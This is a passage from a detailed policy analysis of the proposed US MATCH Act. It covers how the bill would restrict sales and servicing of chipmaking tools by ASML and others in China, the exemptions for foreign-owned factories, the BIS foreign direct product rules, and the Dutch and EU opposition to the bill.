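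ASML could also break Chinese law by complying with the MATCH Act. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A long-term service agreement with SMIC is such a contract, and ASML has offices and employees in China.

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). "Disproportionate" fairly describes a rule that treats a 200 mm factory's dry scanner like a 7 nm line's immersion machine, but it fits less well for the 7 nm line itself, where ASML may still maintain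 scanners whose latest versions it could not sell to the same customer.

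## Supplying a foreign-owned factory in China

Some of the most advanced chip factories in China belong to South Korean and Taiwanese companies. Every version of the MATCH Act exempts these factories from the countrywide ban on sales. Lam Research would still need the BIS license it needs today to ship an etcher to Samsung's factory in Xi'an, but the bill would add no further obstacle. Whether ASML could send an engineer to repair an immersion scanner at SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi would depend on how BIS interpreted the word "exports".

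### What the factories make

| Factory | Owner | Main product | Rough share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | 3D NAND | 35 to 40% of its NAND |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | 40% of its DRAM |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | 3D NAND | 20 to 30% of its NAND |
| Nanjing | TSMC | Logic chips at 28 nm and 16 nm | 3% of its total capacity |

The memory figures are outside estimates because neither Korean company publishes its output by factory. Taiwan's economics ministry gave the figure for Nanjing in September 2025.

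All four factories make advanced-node chips by BIS's definition. The Xi'an and Dalian factories make NAND past the 128-layer limit, Wuxi's DRAM is finer than the 18 nm class, and TSMC's 16 nm process uses fin-shaped transistors. The bill would cut off nearly all supplies to these factories if Chinese companies owned them.

Losing SK Hynix's Wuxi factory would affect DRAM supply well beyond China. SK Hynix makes about a third of the world's DRAM, and Wuxi alone makes roughly 13 percent. Losing the Nanjing factory would be much less of a problem for TSMC.

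### From open-ended permission to annual licenses

When BIS restricted sales to advanced factories in China in October 2022, it gave the foreign owners temporary waivers. In 2023 it moved the Korean companies to a more durable arrangement, "validated end-user" status, which TSMC's Nanjing factory later received too. Once BIS approves a factory, suppliers can ship eligible goods there without individual licenses. The status covered most American goods, software and technology for making chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). In return, the factories had to meet security commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools*.

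BIS announced on 29 August 2025 that it would withdraw the status with 120 days' notice, calling the status a loophole that put competitors at a disadvantage. The Commerce Department said it would license what the factories needed to keep operating, but did not intend to license extra capacity or better technology (The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*). TSMC's status ended on 31 December 2025, the same day as the Korean companies' (The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*).

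Licensing every shipment separately would have been slow, and BIS expected about 1,000 more applications a year. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments* reported that BIS instead approved annual licenses for the two companies a day before the old system expired. They must reapply each year (SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025)). TSMC received a similar license for Nanjing, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. replaces open-ended China fab access with annual licenses*, a parts distributor's summary of Reuters reports.

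The new licenses cover certain equipment and technology in limited quantities, so a factory that underestimates its needs may have to go back to BIS during the year. They also let the U.S. government ask for something in return each year.

### The position in late 2026

SK Hynix's attempt to expand its Dalian factory shows how tight the present rules are. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, wanted US tools to fill empty clean-room space there and argued that the extra production would help pay for two NAND factories in New York, which would cost about $45 billion. Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August. In late October Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, still opposed sending more American tools to China for upgrades or expansion, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The company also needed the Treasury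 to waive separate restrictions on investment in China, and it was still negotiating the 2027 license to keep its existing lines supplied.

By 6 December Solidigm had scrapped the New York factories. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, links the decision to the trouble over Dalian. Financing may also have contributed, since Solidigm had halted its review of a stock market listing.

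Yet both Korean companies are upgrading other lines in China. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that they are raising equipment spending at their NAND factories there through 2027. According to *Reuters* (2026), Kommersant's Russian summary of a report by the news agency, Samsung confirmed in October that it was modernising and said it was working closely with Washington.

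This is hard to reconcile with a policy against upgrades. Some of the spending may go to tools from other countries, which often need no US license. BIS may also be flexible about what counts as maintenance. For example, if Samsung replaces a worn-out etcher with the current model, the new machine can probably etch deeper holes.

### An exemption from the bill, not from BIS rules

The MATCH Act would leave this licensing system in place. Its exemption limits the new controls that Congress would order, but it doesn't authorize any shipment or repeal any existing rule. The U.S. Senate bill also expressly preserves the Commerce Secretary's power to control exports. Lam would therefore still need a license to ship its etcher to Xi'an, and BIS could refuse an upgrade even if the bill exempts it.

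The annual certificate to Congress could make approval harder. The agencies must certify that officials apply the bill's policy or presumption of denial to covered equipment, and the clause makes no exception for foreign-owned factories. If BIS routinely approved machines for Samsung's factory in Xi'an, it could sign the certificate only by interpreting the clause as including the exemption. That would be a reasonable reading, but an official who wanted to refuse Samsung could cite the literal wording.

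### Who qualifies

To qualify, a factory must exist on the date of enactment and remain "owned and operated" by a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both outside the countries of concern.

Both House texts repeat the exemption in the factory ban, where it protects advanced-node plants. The Senate bill does not need to repeat it, because its production test covers only factories with Chinese owners or operators.

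A company's headquarters matter more than its place of registration. SMIC is registered in the Cayman Islands but would not count as foreign, because its head office is in Shanghai. The exemption does not require the owner to come from an allied country, although the sponsors' summary describes it as one for "U.S.- or allied-controlled" facilities.

The wording also causes a problem that the sponsors can hardly have intended. Samsung runs its Xi'an factory through a local subsidiary, Samsung (China) Semiconductor, and SK Hynix and TSMC have similar subsidiaries in Wuxi and Nanjing. If these subsidiaries count as "headquartered" in China, none of the factories meets the second condition, and under the Senate bill they would also fall under the factory ban. BIS would almost certainly consider the location of the South Korean or Taiwanese parent instead, but the drafters could have avoided the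 question by referring only to the ultimate parent.

The two earlier texts exempt a "fabrication facility", while the amended House bill exempts a "manufacturing facility". SK Hynix also has a plant in Chongqing that packages finished chips. The plant would fit the amended wording better, which could matter if it needed a listed tool.

### New buildings, new owners and joint ventures

For a factory that makes advanced-node chips, the likely results are:

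| Change after enactment | Countrywide ban | Factory ban |
|---|---|---|
| New tools in the existing building | Exempt | Exempt |
| New building on the same site | Applies | Applies under both House texts, but not the Senate bill |
| Sale to another foreign company | Exempt | Exempt |
| Sale to a Chinese company | Applies | Applies |
| Joint venture that the foreign company controls and runs | Probably exempt | Probably exempt, unless the partner is a covered company |
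| Joint venture that a Chinese company controls | Applies | Applies |

None of the texts defines where one facility ends and another begins. BIS already treats each building as a separate facility. Under that approach, a new Samsung building in Xi'an would not have "existed" on the date of enactment, so Samsung could not equip it with covered machines. Under the House texts, Samsung also could not buy ordinary pumps for the building if it made advanced-node chips.

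The empty space in Dalian is a harder case. A spare clean room inside a working factory is part of an existing facility, but a finished shell that has never held a machine is arguably not yet a fabrication facility. The distinction could matter because SK Hynix broke ground on a second building at Dalian in 2022. The distinction also gives foreign owners a reason to start production in a new building before the president signs the bill.

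The bill sets no limit on capacity or technology inside an existing building. Samsung could double the number of layers in its chips without losing the exemption. BIS's current licensing policy is stricter on this point.

The exemption requires a factory's owner to be "a company" based abroad, but not the same company as before. Intel's sale of its Dalian factory to SK Hynix would therefore not have ended the exemption. A sale to a Chinese buyer would end it, and the word "remains" suggests that a later sale to a foreign company would not restore it.

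A Chinese buyer of a foreign-owned factory would keep the machines already there, because the bill doesn't order anyone to remove them. Buying the machines directly would transfer them to a new user, which would require a license for the covered ones. The buyer might avoid this by buying shares of the local subsidiary, which would formally remain the user. Either way, the buyer would struggle to get parts and repairs. Chinese buyers would presumably pay less for such a factory, so foreign owners would find it harder to leave China.

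The bill doesn't specify how much of a joint venture's factory the foreign company must own. In 2024 SK Hynix's contract chipmaking business agreed to sell 49.9 percent of its Wuxi subsidiary, which makes older chips, to a local state-owned investor. With the remaining 50.1 percent, the Korean side would probably still count as the owner, since BIS's existing rules generally depend on whether a Chinese company holds a majority. STMicroelectronics has only 49 percent of its silicon carbide venture with Sanan in Chongqing, so that factory probably wouldn't count as foreign-owned. It's unclear whether a 50–50 venture would. The foreign company must also operate the factory, so a passive majority stake isn't enough.

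The House bill as introduced and the Senate bill also extend the factory ban to a covered company's partners in joint ventures and technology transfer agreements. The exemption offers no protection from this clause.

Samsung and SK Hynix may already have this problem. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes reported deals to license YMTC's patents for bonding wafers together in 3D NAND. A patent license gives permission to use an invention and need not involve sharing know-how, so it is not obviously a technology transfer agreement. But both bills also cover any "other similar type of arrangement". If that phrase is read broadly, Samsung's Xi'an factory could lose its supplies because Samsung had paid to use YMTC's patents. Beijing might also stop the deals, since its draft rule would require an export license for the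 bonding technology.

### Does the exemption cover an engineer's visit?

The countrywide controls in every text apply to exports, reexports, transfers and servicing, but the exemption excludes only "exports" to a qualifying factory. ASML might therefore not be allowed to repair an immersion scanner that fails at SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi. Nam (2026), in *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map*, pointed out in November that this wording leaves repairs, calibration and software updates in doubt.

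Once the controls applied to Dutch companies, the two readings would have these results:

| Reading of the exemption | House bill as introduced; Senate bill | Amended House bill |
|---|---|---|
| It covers servicing | No new restriction on the visit | No new restriction on the visit |
| It covers only deliveries | License needed, policy of denial | License needed, no standard set |

On the narrower reading, ASML could ship the replacement part but might not be able to send anyone to install it. SK Hynix's own engineers might not be able to install it either if they flew in from South Korea, because the definition of servicing doesn't depend on who does the work. The problem would be limited to covered equipment. Wuxi would not be a covered facility, so ASML could keep repairing the dry scanners there unless the agencies listed those too.

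The wording favours the narrower reading. The drafters named servicing separately in the controls but left it out of the exemption a few words later. They also knew how to exempt a factory completely, since both House texts do so in the factory ban.

The sponsors' description, however, suggests that the exemption covers servicing as well as sales. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts says that the bill prohibits "the sale or servicing" of essential tools except at the exempt facilities. This reading also makes more practical sense. Installation counts as servicing, so if the exemption covered only sales, SK Hynix could buy a new scanner but would have nobody to install it.

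Taking "exports" literally would also defeat much of the exemption. The bill adopts the definitions in the Export Control Reform Act, under which an export ordinarily leaves the United States and a shipment between two foreign countries is a reexport. Lam could then ship an etcher to Samsung's Xi'an factory from California but not from Malaysia, and ASML could not ship a scanner from the Netherlands to SK Hynix's Wuxi factory. Congress can't sensibly have meant to exempt Korean-owned factories but not the lithography machines they depend on. BIS would therefore have to read "exports" more broadly, and it could include servicing in that reading.

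The annual certificate in the Senate bill gives further but weak support to the narrower view. It refers to the servicing of "any such item located in a country of concern", with no exception for foreign owners. But the same sentence also omits the exemption for exports, so it is a poor guide to what the drafters wanted.

The broader reading is better overall, because the narrower one would leave the exempt factories with machines they could not install or maintain. BIS would probably make the final decision. Under the amended House bill, it could also avoid the issue by licensing routine servicing at these factories for a year at a time, as it already does with equipment. Under a policy of denial, it would have much less room to grant such licenses.

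Baumgartner's June version for the U.S. House defence bill kept the same wording. Adding "reexports, transfers and servicing" after "exports" would make clear that it covers those activities too.

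## Shipping a machine made in the Netherlands or Japan

If ASML assembles an NXT:2050i immersion scanner in Veldhoven and sells it to the hypothetical maker of 28 nm car chips, it needs only a Dutch license. A seller shipping the same scanner from a factory in Texas would need a license from BIS. BIS already claims authority over the Dutch-made scanner because of the chips inside it, but leaves the licensing decision to the Dutch government. Every version of the MATCH Act would end that arrangement unless the Netherlands adopted controls equivalent to the bill's.

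### The share of American parts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* separates jurisdiction from licensing, so a foreign machine may be "subject to the EAR" and still need no license.

The oldest test of jurisdiction is the de minimis threshold. A foreign-made product going to China is normally outside US rules if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value. The limit is 10 percent for a few countries under the strictest embargoes. A part is "controlled" if it would need a license to be shipped to the same destination on its own.

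Suppose a scanner sells for $80 million and contains $30 million of American parts, of which $12 million are controlled. The controlled share is 15 percent, below the 25 percent threshold, so US rules do not cover the scanner. ASML does not publish the real share, but it is probably below 25 percent for the older immersion models, because BIS would hardly have needed to cut the threshold to zero for them in 2023 if they had already exceeded 25 percent.

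BIS has since removed the threshold in more cases. For the most restricted tools, including the NXT:2050i, one US-origin chip is now enough to make a shipment to anywhere in China subject to US export rules, unless an exclusion applies. For most other chipmaking tools, one such chip is enough if the buyer has a footnote 5 designation on the Entity List.

By April 2026 that second provision also covered tools going to any Chinese factory that the supplier knows makes advanced logic or DRAM chips. On its own, it seems to cover an NXT:1980i going to SMIC's 7 nm line. But another paragraph of the same section keeps the normal threshold for that scanner if the exporting country has put it on a control list, as the Netherlands has. The two paragraphs do not refer to each other, which leaves some doubt about whether the second provision covers that sale.

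### The chip inside the machine

ASML could try to avoid these rules by buying its chips outside the United States. The two foreign direct product rules of December 2024 make that nearly useless, because they look at how a chip was made:

1. An American company uses US technology to build a deposition tool.
2. A foundry in Taiwan uses the tool to make a controller chip.
3. ASML buys the chip and installs it in a scanner in Veldhoven.

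The scanner is then subject to the EAR, even though neither it nor the chip was made in the United States. The rules also cover machines made directly with certain US technology or software, or in a plant that depends on US equipment.

The equipment rule, section 734.9(k), applies to the most restricted tools when the supplier knows they are going to China or another country under a US arms embargo, whoever the buyer is. The footnote 5 rule, section 734.9(e)(3), applies to nearly all other chipmaking equipment, including ordinary furnaces, when the supplier knows that a footnote 5 company is involved. This includes supplying a part for a machine that such a company has ordered from someone else.

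Tracing every chip in a scanner back to the tools that made it would be close to impossible. The Bureau of Industry and Security instead reviewed supply chain data and found certain American tools in so many chip factories that it presumes every chip has passed through at least one. It therefore treats the presence of even one chip as a red flag, which the exporter has to resolve before shipping. Production includes assembly, testing and packaging, so a chip from a factory with only Dutch and Japanese machines could still count if it was later tested with an American tool.

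The presumption is reasonable as a statement about the industry, since Applied Materials, Lam and KLA sell to almost every large chipmaker. It is a much weaker reason for controlling an $80 million machine, because a $4 chip would be 0.000005 percent of the price. BIS answers that the machine cannot work without its chips, and that nobody could have made them without American technology.

### The exclusion for allied countries

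BIS then waives most of this authority. Under the equipment rule, a foreign-made tool needs no US license if the exporter is in a listed country and neither it nor its parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), a copy of the rules revised to December 2025, has the same list. An exporter in any other country is also exempt if that country has equivalent controls.

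ASML therefore needs no US license to ship the NXT:2050i from Veldhoven. The exclusion applies even if the Dutch government controls such tools less strictly than the US government does.

South Korea and Malaysia are not on the list. For a foreign-made tool that contains a chip, the two rules of December 2024 work out as follows:

| Exporter | Most restricted tool, any buyer in China | 3B993 tool, footnote 5 buyer | Ordinary 3B991 tool, footnote 5 buyer |
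|---|---|---|---|
| ASML in the Netherlands, or Tokyo Electron in Japan | No US license | No US license | No US license |
| Korean company in South Korea | License, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | License, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | No US license |
| ASML or Tokyo Electron shipping from Malaysia | License, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls | License | No US license |
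| American or Korean company shipping from Malaysia | License, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls | License | License |
| Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands | License | License | No US license |

South Korea falls in between because it belongs to a wider group of friendly countries, A:5. An ordinary Korean furnace shipped to a footnote 5 factory comes under US jurisdiction but needs no license under these two rules.

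The rows for Malaysia help explain why American toolmakers complain. The United States is not on its own list of excluded countries, so an American company needs a license to ship an ordinary tool from Malaysia to a footnote 5 buyer. ASML or Tokyo Electron could ship the same tool from Malaysia without one.

### From talks to certification

Under the bill, American officials would start by negotiating. The U.S. Senate bill's opening findings describe a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" as the best and most sustainable way to align controls. The amended House bill drops that finding but would have the agencies report what further incentives they need. Neither text provides money or trade concessions for officials to offer.

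An ally could satisfy either text with controls that have "the same practical effect" as those in the bill. It is hard to say whether Dutch licensing could do so. In written answers to parliament on 15 June, Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma (2026) drew three principles from the EU's regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses): controls do not single out countries, officials judge each application on its merits, and an export control is not an export ban. An announced policy of refusing Chinese buyers would conflict with all three.

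The legal obstacle to a countrywide ban may be smaller than it appears, because the EU regulation lets a member state prohibit some exports for reasons of public security. The Dutch government could also refuse each application to send an immersion scanner to China without announcing a policy, which might have the same practical effect as a ban. But this would be hard to defend as case-by-case review if the government refused sales to a maker of car chips as consistently as sales to SMIC.

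If the talks failed, the texts would proceed differently:

| | Senate bill | Amended House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Separate for each ally | One for all allies, or else a list of those that have not matched US controls |
| What triggers US controls | A finding that the ally has not matched, that talks have failed and that delay would materially harm US security | The absence of a certificate covering all allies |
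| Exports affected | Those of the ally concerned | Those of the allies on the list |

The House bill as introduced also makes the agencies certify all the allies together, which is a demanding test. Covered equipment can include components, so Germany could count as an allied supplier country because of Zeiss's optics, and Switzerland because of its matching-network makers. If there were eight such countries and each had an independent 90 percent chance of matching the U.S. controls in time, the chance that all eight would is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent.

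Under the amended House bill, the export rules would apply only to the countries on the list, so one country's failure would not put every ally's exports under US control. The rule on servicing covered facilities is not limited to those countries.

A reluctant administration could probably avoid acting under either bill. Under the Senate bill, officials could decline to find that diplomatic channels were exhausted or that delay would harm national security, and without those findings Commerce has no duty to act. Under the amended House bill, US controls follow automatically from the lack of a certificate, but if the agencies sent Congress neither a certificate nor a list, Commerce would have no identified allies whose exports it had to control.

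The Senate bill also omits the word "covered" from its test for success, apparently by mistake, so an ally must control "all semiconductor manufacturing equipment" under its jurisdiction. Under a literal reading, the Netherlands would fail if it controlled every immersion scanner but not old dry ones.

Commerce could lift its controls on an ally that later adopted matching ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its controls. Under the amended House bill, "licensing administration policies or practices" could count as weakening. American officials would therefore have to keep monitoring how Dutch officials decide individual applications, which the Dutch government would presumably dislike as much as the original demand.

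### How BIS could take control of the sale

If the Netherlands did not match the controls in time, BIS could use its existing theory of jurisdiction to control the NXT:2050i. It could remove the Netherlands from the list of 33 countries, and the equipment rule would immediately require a US license, unless BIS considered the existing Dutch controls equivalent. The amended text before the U.S. House of Representatives mentions this method, "removing existing license exemptions". BIS would also have to tighten its case-by-case review for a buyer like the maker of car chips.

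BIS would have to write a new rule to restrict shipping an NXT:1980i to the same company, because the equipment rule does not cover the machine and the buyer has no footnote 5 marking. All three texts would support such a rule, because an "applicable item" can be any foreign product with "more than zero percent" US content, or with a chip presumptively designed or made using technology, software or equipment that is subject to the EAR. The Senate bill counts any US-origin content, even an uncontrolled screw, while the amended House bill counts only controlled content. This difference would rarely matter for a modern machine, since the provision on chips would cover it anyway.

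BIS could also restrict the scanner's parts instead of the scanner itself. For example, it could allow a laser to be shipped from San Diego to Veldhoven only on the condition that ASML not install it in a machine for China. Both the Senate bill and the amended House bill allow this. It would be easier to defend under international law than a claim based on a $4 chip, because a country's right to control goods leaving its own territory is not in dispute.

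The amended House bill would also require BIS to write to the chief executives of companies that make covered equipment or components in allied countries and in countries of concern, explaining the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. The letters would make it hard for ASML and Tokyo Electron to claim they didn't know the rules, but would presumably have less effect on Chinese toolmakers.

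### The clause on unilateral controls

The amended House bill does not direct the agencies to enact "unilateral controls" that allies fail to match. The effect of this clause on American companies depends on whether US controls on allied exports count as matching.

If the allies do not act, the clause undermines most of the bill. A Dutch refusal would release Commerce from its duty to restrict Lam and Applied. It might also release Commerce from its duty to control ASML's exports, since the United States would be imposing those controls unilaterally too, and the allies' inaction would then make the whole act ineffective.

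The clause is better read as requiring that American and allied companies face the same restrictions, whichever government imposes them. The ban on American sales would then be mandatory if allies adopted matching controls or if Commerce successfully imposed equivalent ones on allied exports. If Commerce issued rules that ASML or Tokyo Electron ignored, American toolmakers could argue that the controls had become unilateral in practice and that the act no longer required BIS to restrict their sales.

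That would give Lam and Applied a strong interest in seeing US rules enforced against their foreign competitors. It would also let an administration that disliked the ban enforce it weakly abroad and then cite the result as a reason to relax it at home. The clause would not repeal any existing control. The Senate bill has no equivalent clause, so under it Commerce would have to restrict American companies whatever the allies did.

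### The Dutch campaign

The Dutch government has objected more sharply as the bill has advanced. On 12 May, the trade minister said in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026) that every country is responsible for its own export control laws and that the cabinet viewed the bill "with concern". The prime minister and two other ministers had already raised the bill during the Dutch royal couple's visit to the United States. In its June answers, the cabinet said it opposed the bill's reach beyond US borders, but it still accepted that the Netherlands shares its partners' security worries.

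Later in June Sjoerdsma met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington, according to The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. It was the second such visit by Dutch ministers in a short period. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported that he seemed mainly irritated afterwards.

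By 18 November the Dutch government was telling POLITICO that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). None of the bill's published texts would shut ASML out of China entirely. It could still sell dry scanners to many factories there, unless the agencies listed those as well, and could still supply foreign-owned plants.

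In the same debate, Sjoerdsma said that if the bill passed, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures (Reuters, relayed by Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). Asking for non-enforcement is sensible, given how much discretion the texts leave to American officials.

Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" around the time of a technology summit with France on 2 December. On 3 December, Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) reported that the lower house of the Dutch parliament was writing to Congress, an unusual step between legislatures. In the letter, the house argued that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends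 letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 5 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten had then announced his own appeal to Congress.

### Other governments and the companies

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at the EU trade ministers' meeting on 30 November. Several ministers raised the bill with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. According to Xinhua, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but offered closer coordination on an equal footing. His offer leaves room for a deal on particular machines or factories.

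Japan has not campaigned publicly as the Netherlands has, though it has as much at stake. Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, and Nikon would lose the same scanner market. When Japan tightened its own equipment controls in 2023, its trade minister said they were not aimed at any particular country. An explicit ban covering all of China would be awkward for the Japanese government for much the same reason as for the Dutch government.

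Quell reports that ASML had record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. If China accounts for the expected 20 percent of sales, ASML's sales there are about €2.3 billion a quarter. Losing much of that would hurt, but Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes's description of the bill as "disastrous" for the company is hard to reconcile with these results. ASML's lens supplier Zeiss, which would lose business with every cancelled scanner order, warned of a disproportionate burden on European high-tech companies and of disruption to global supply chains.

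China objects to the bill as "long-arm jurisdiction". People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that on 7 April, five days after the House bill appeared, China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws of this kind. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that China plans to list foreign organisations and individuals who help carry out such laws, and that its countermeasures could also apply outside China. ASML could be put on that list for obeying BIS.

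Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the supporters' main argument in April when he said, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips." This is nearly true of immersion scanners at advanced nodes, but clearly false of many of the etchers and furnaces that the bill would also restrict. People's Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, replies that the United States has no monopoly on the equipment, which is also why the sponsors want to bind the allies.

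### Sovereignty and lost orders

The Dutch objection is mainly about who decides which exports to allow. The Netherlands already licenses exports of every current immersion model. Under the bill, Dutch officials could keep that role only if they made the decisions Congress wants.

Other countries could also adopt the principle behind the US claim. In October 2025 China announced that foreign products containing as little as 0.1 percent of Chinese rare earths by value would need a Chinese export license, then suspended the rule a month later as part of a truce with the United States. If a government accepts that one chip gives the US jurisdiction over a scanner, it has a weaker argument against China claiming jurisdiction because of the rare earths in the scanner's magnets.

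Supporters answer that sovereignty does not entitle an ally to profit from American restraint. If BIS refuses Lam a license to sell YMTC an etcher and Tokyo Electron makes the sale, the United States loses revenue and YMTC still gets its machine. Over several years, such sales also fund the foreign company's research. The argument is a good one when applied to etching and deposition, where American and Japanese companies compete directly.

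The argument that foreign toolmakers take orders their American rivals refuse does not apply to immersion scanners, because ASML has no American rival in that market. ASML does compete with KLA in measurement tools, but that is a much smaller business. The case for restricting ASML's scanners therefore has to rest on security, where the disagreement is about how much risk a 28 nm factory presents. The Dutch government calls its own approach "surgical", a word close to the one BIS used to describe its controls in 2023.

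The sponsors can fairly reply that BIS has waited since December 2024 for the excluded countries to use their own powers, and that those countries still allow sales and repairs BIS would refuse. Asking again without a deadline would probably produce the same result. But this is a reason to press the allies hard over advanced factories, where the gap between their rules and BIS's is easiest to criticise. It is less persuasive for the maker of car chips, because BIS allows American companies to supply it with many tools.

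### Could Washington enforce the rule against ASML?

ASML would find it difficult to defy BIS because so much of the company is in the United States. Its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes lasers for immersion scanners and develops the light source for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. A factory in Wilton, Connecticut, makes modules for both kinds of scanner, and another ASML business in Silicon Valley develops lithography software. BIS does not need help from a Dutch court to stop goods and technology from leaving any of these sites.

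Immersion scanners are the only machines for which ASML might find another laser. Japan's Gigaphoton makes compatible light sources, which ASML could use in machines for China. ASML would also have to replace the modules made in Connecticut, and the machine would still be subject to American controls if BIS relied on the chips embedded in it. Japan would face the same pressure to stop Gigaphoton from supplying the lasers. An all-foreign scanner is therefore technically conceivable, but it would be a poor basis for a business.

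A civil fine under the Export Control Reform Act can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $160 million for an $80 million scanner. Individuals who wilfully break the rules face up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also deny a company access to American goods, which would hurt ASML far more than a fine.

That last threat is hard to carry out. Intel, Micron and the American factories of TSMC and Samsung all depend on ASML's machines, and no other company makes extreme ultraviolet scanners. If BIS cut off ASML's supply of parts from San Diego and Connecticut, it would delay the chip factories that the US government has spent billions to attract. Washington could more credibly threaten narrow measures, such as conditions on individual laser shipments or legal charges over a particular sale.

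Experience suggests that it might not need to go further. When BIS extended its foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped shipping chips to Huawei, one of its largest customers, within months. The dispute over ASML's two older scanners in 2023 and 2024 may be the best guide to how the MATCH Act would work. After the US imposed its own licensing on these Dutch machines, the Dutch government wrote its own rule and regained control of the licensing decisions. It would have to be stricter this time, because a Dutch license requirement would be enough only if officials refused nearly every application.

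The EU could make compliance harder by adding the MATCH Act to its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that European law has several ways of softening such measures but declined to speculate about using them. But when the EU applied the statute to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, large companies such as the French oil group Total left Iran anyway because they valued the American market and financial system more. ASML's choice would be harder, since China is a far larger customer than Iran was for most of those companies, and Beijing could punish ASML for complying.

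A scanner sale is easy to detect because the machine travels in dozens of crates, takes months to install and comes from one of two companies. Sales by Tokyo Electron and Nikon are similarly easy to detect, and Tokyo Electron also has American customers and subsidiaries to protect.

The ban on supplying covered facilities would be much harder to enforce. It would apply to a small German company that sells valves to SMIC, if the valves contain a chip. That company might have no American parts, staff or customers, and it would not necessarily receive a letter from BIS. American officials would have to learn about the sale, and their main sanction would be to cut the company off from American goods that it might not buy anyway. SMIC could buy ordinary equipment from such suppliers even while ASML, which has far more to lose in the United States, obeyed the rule.
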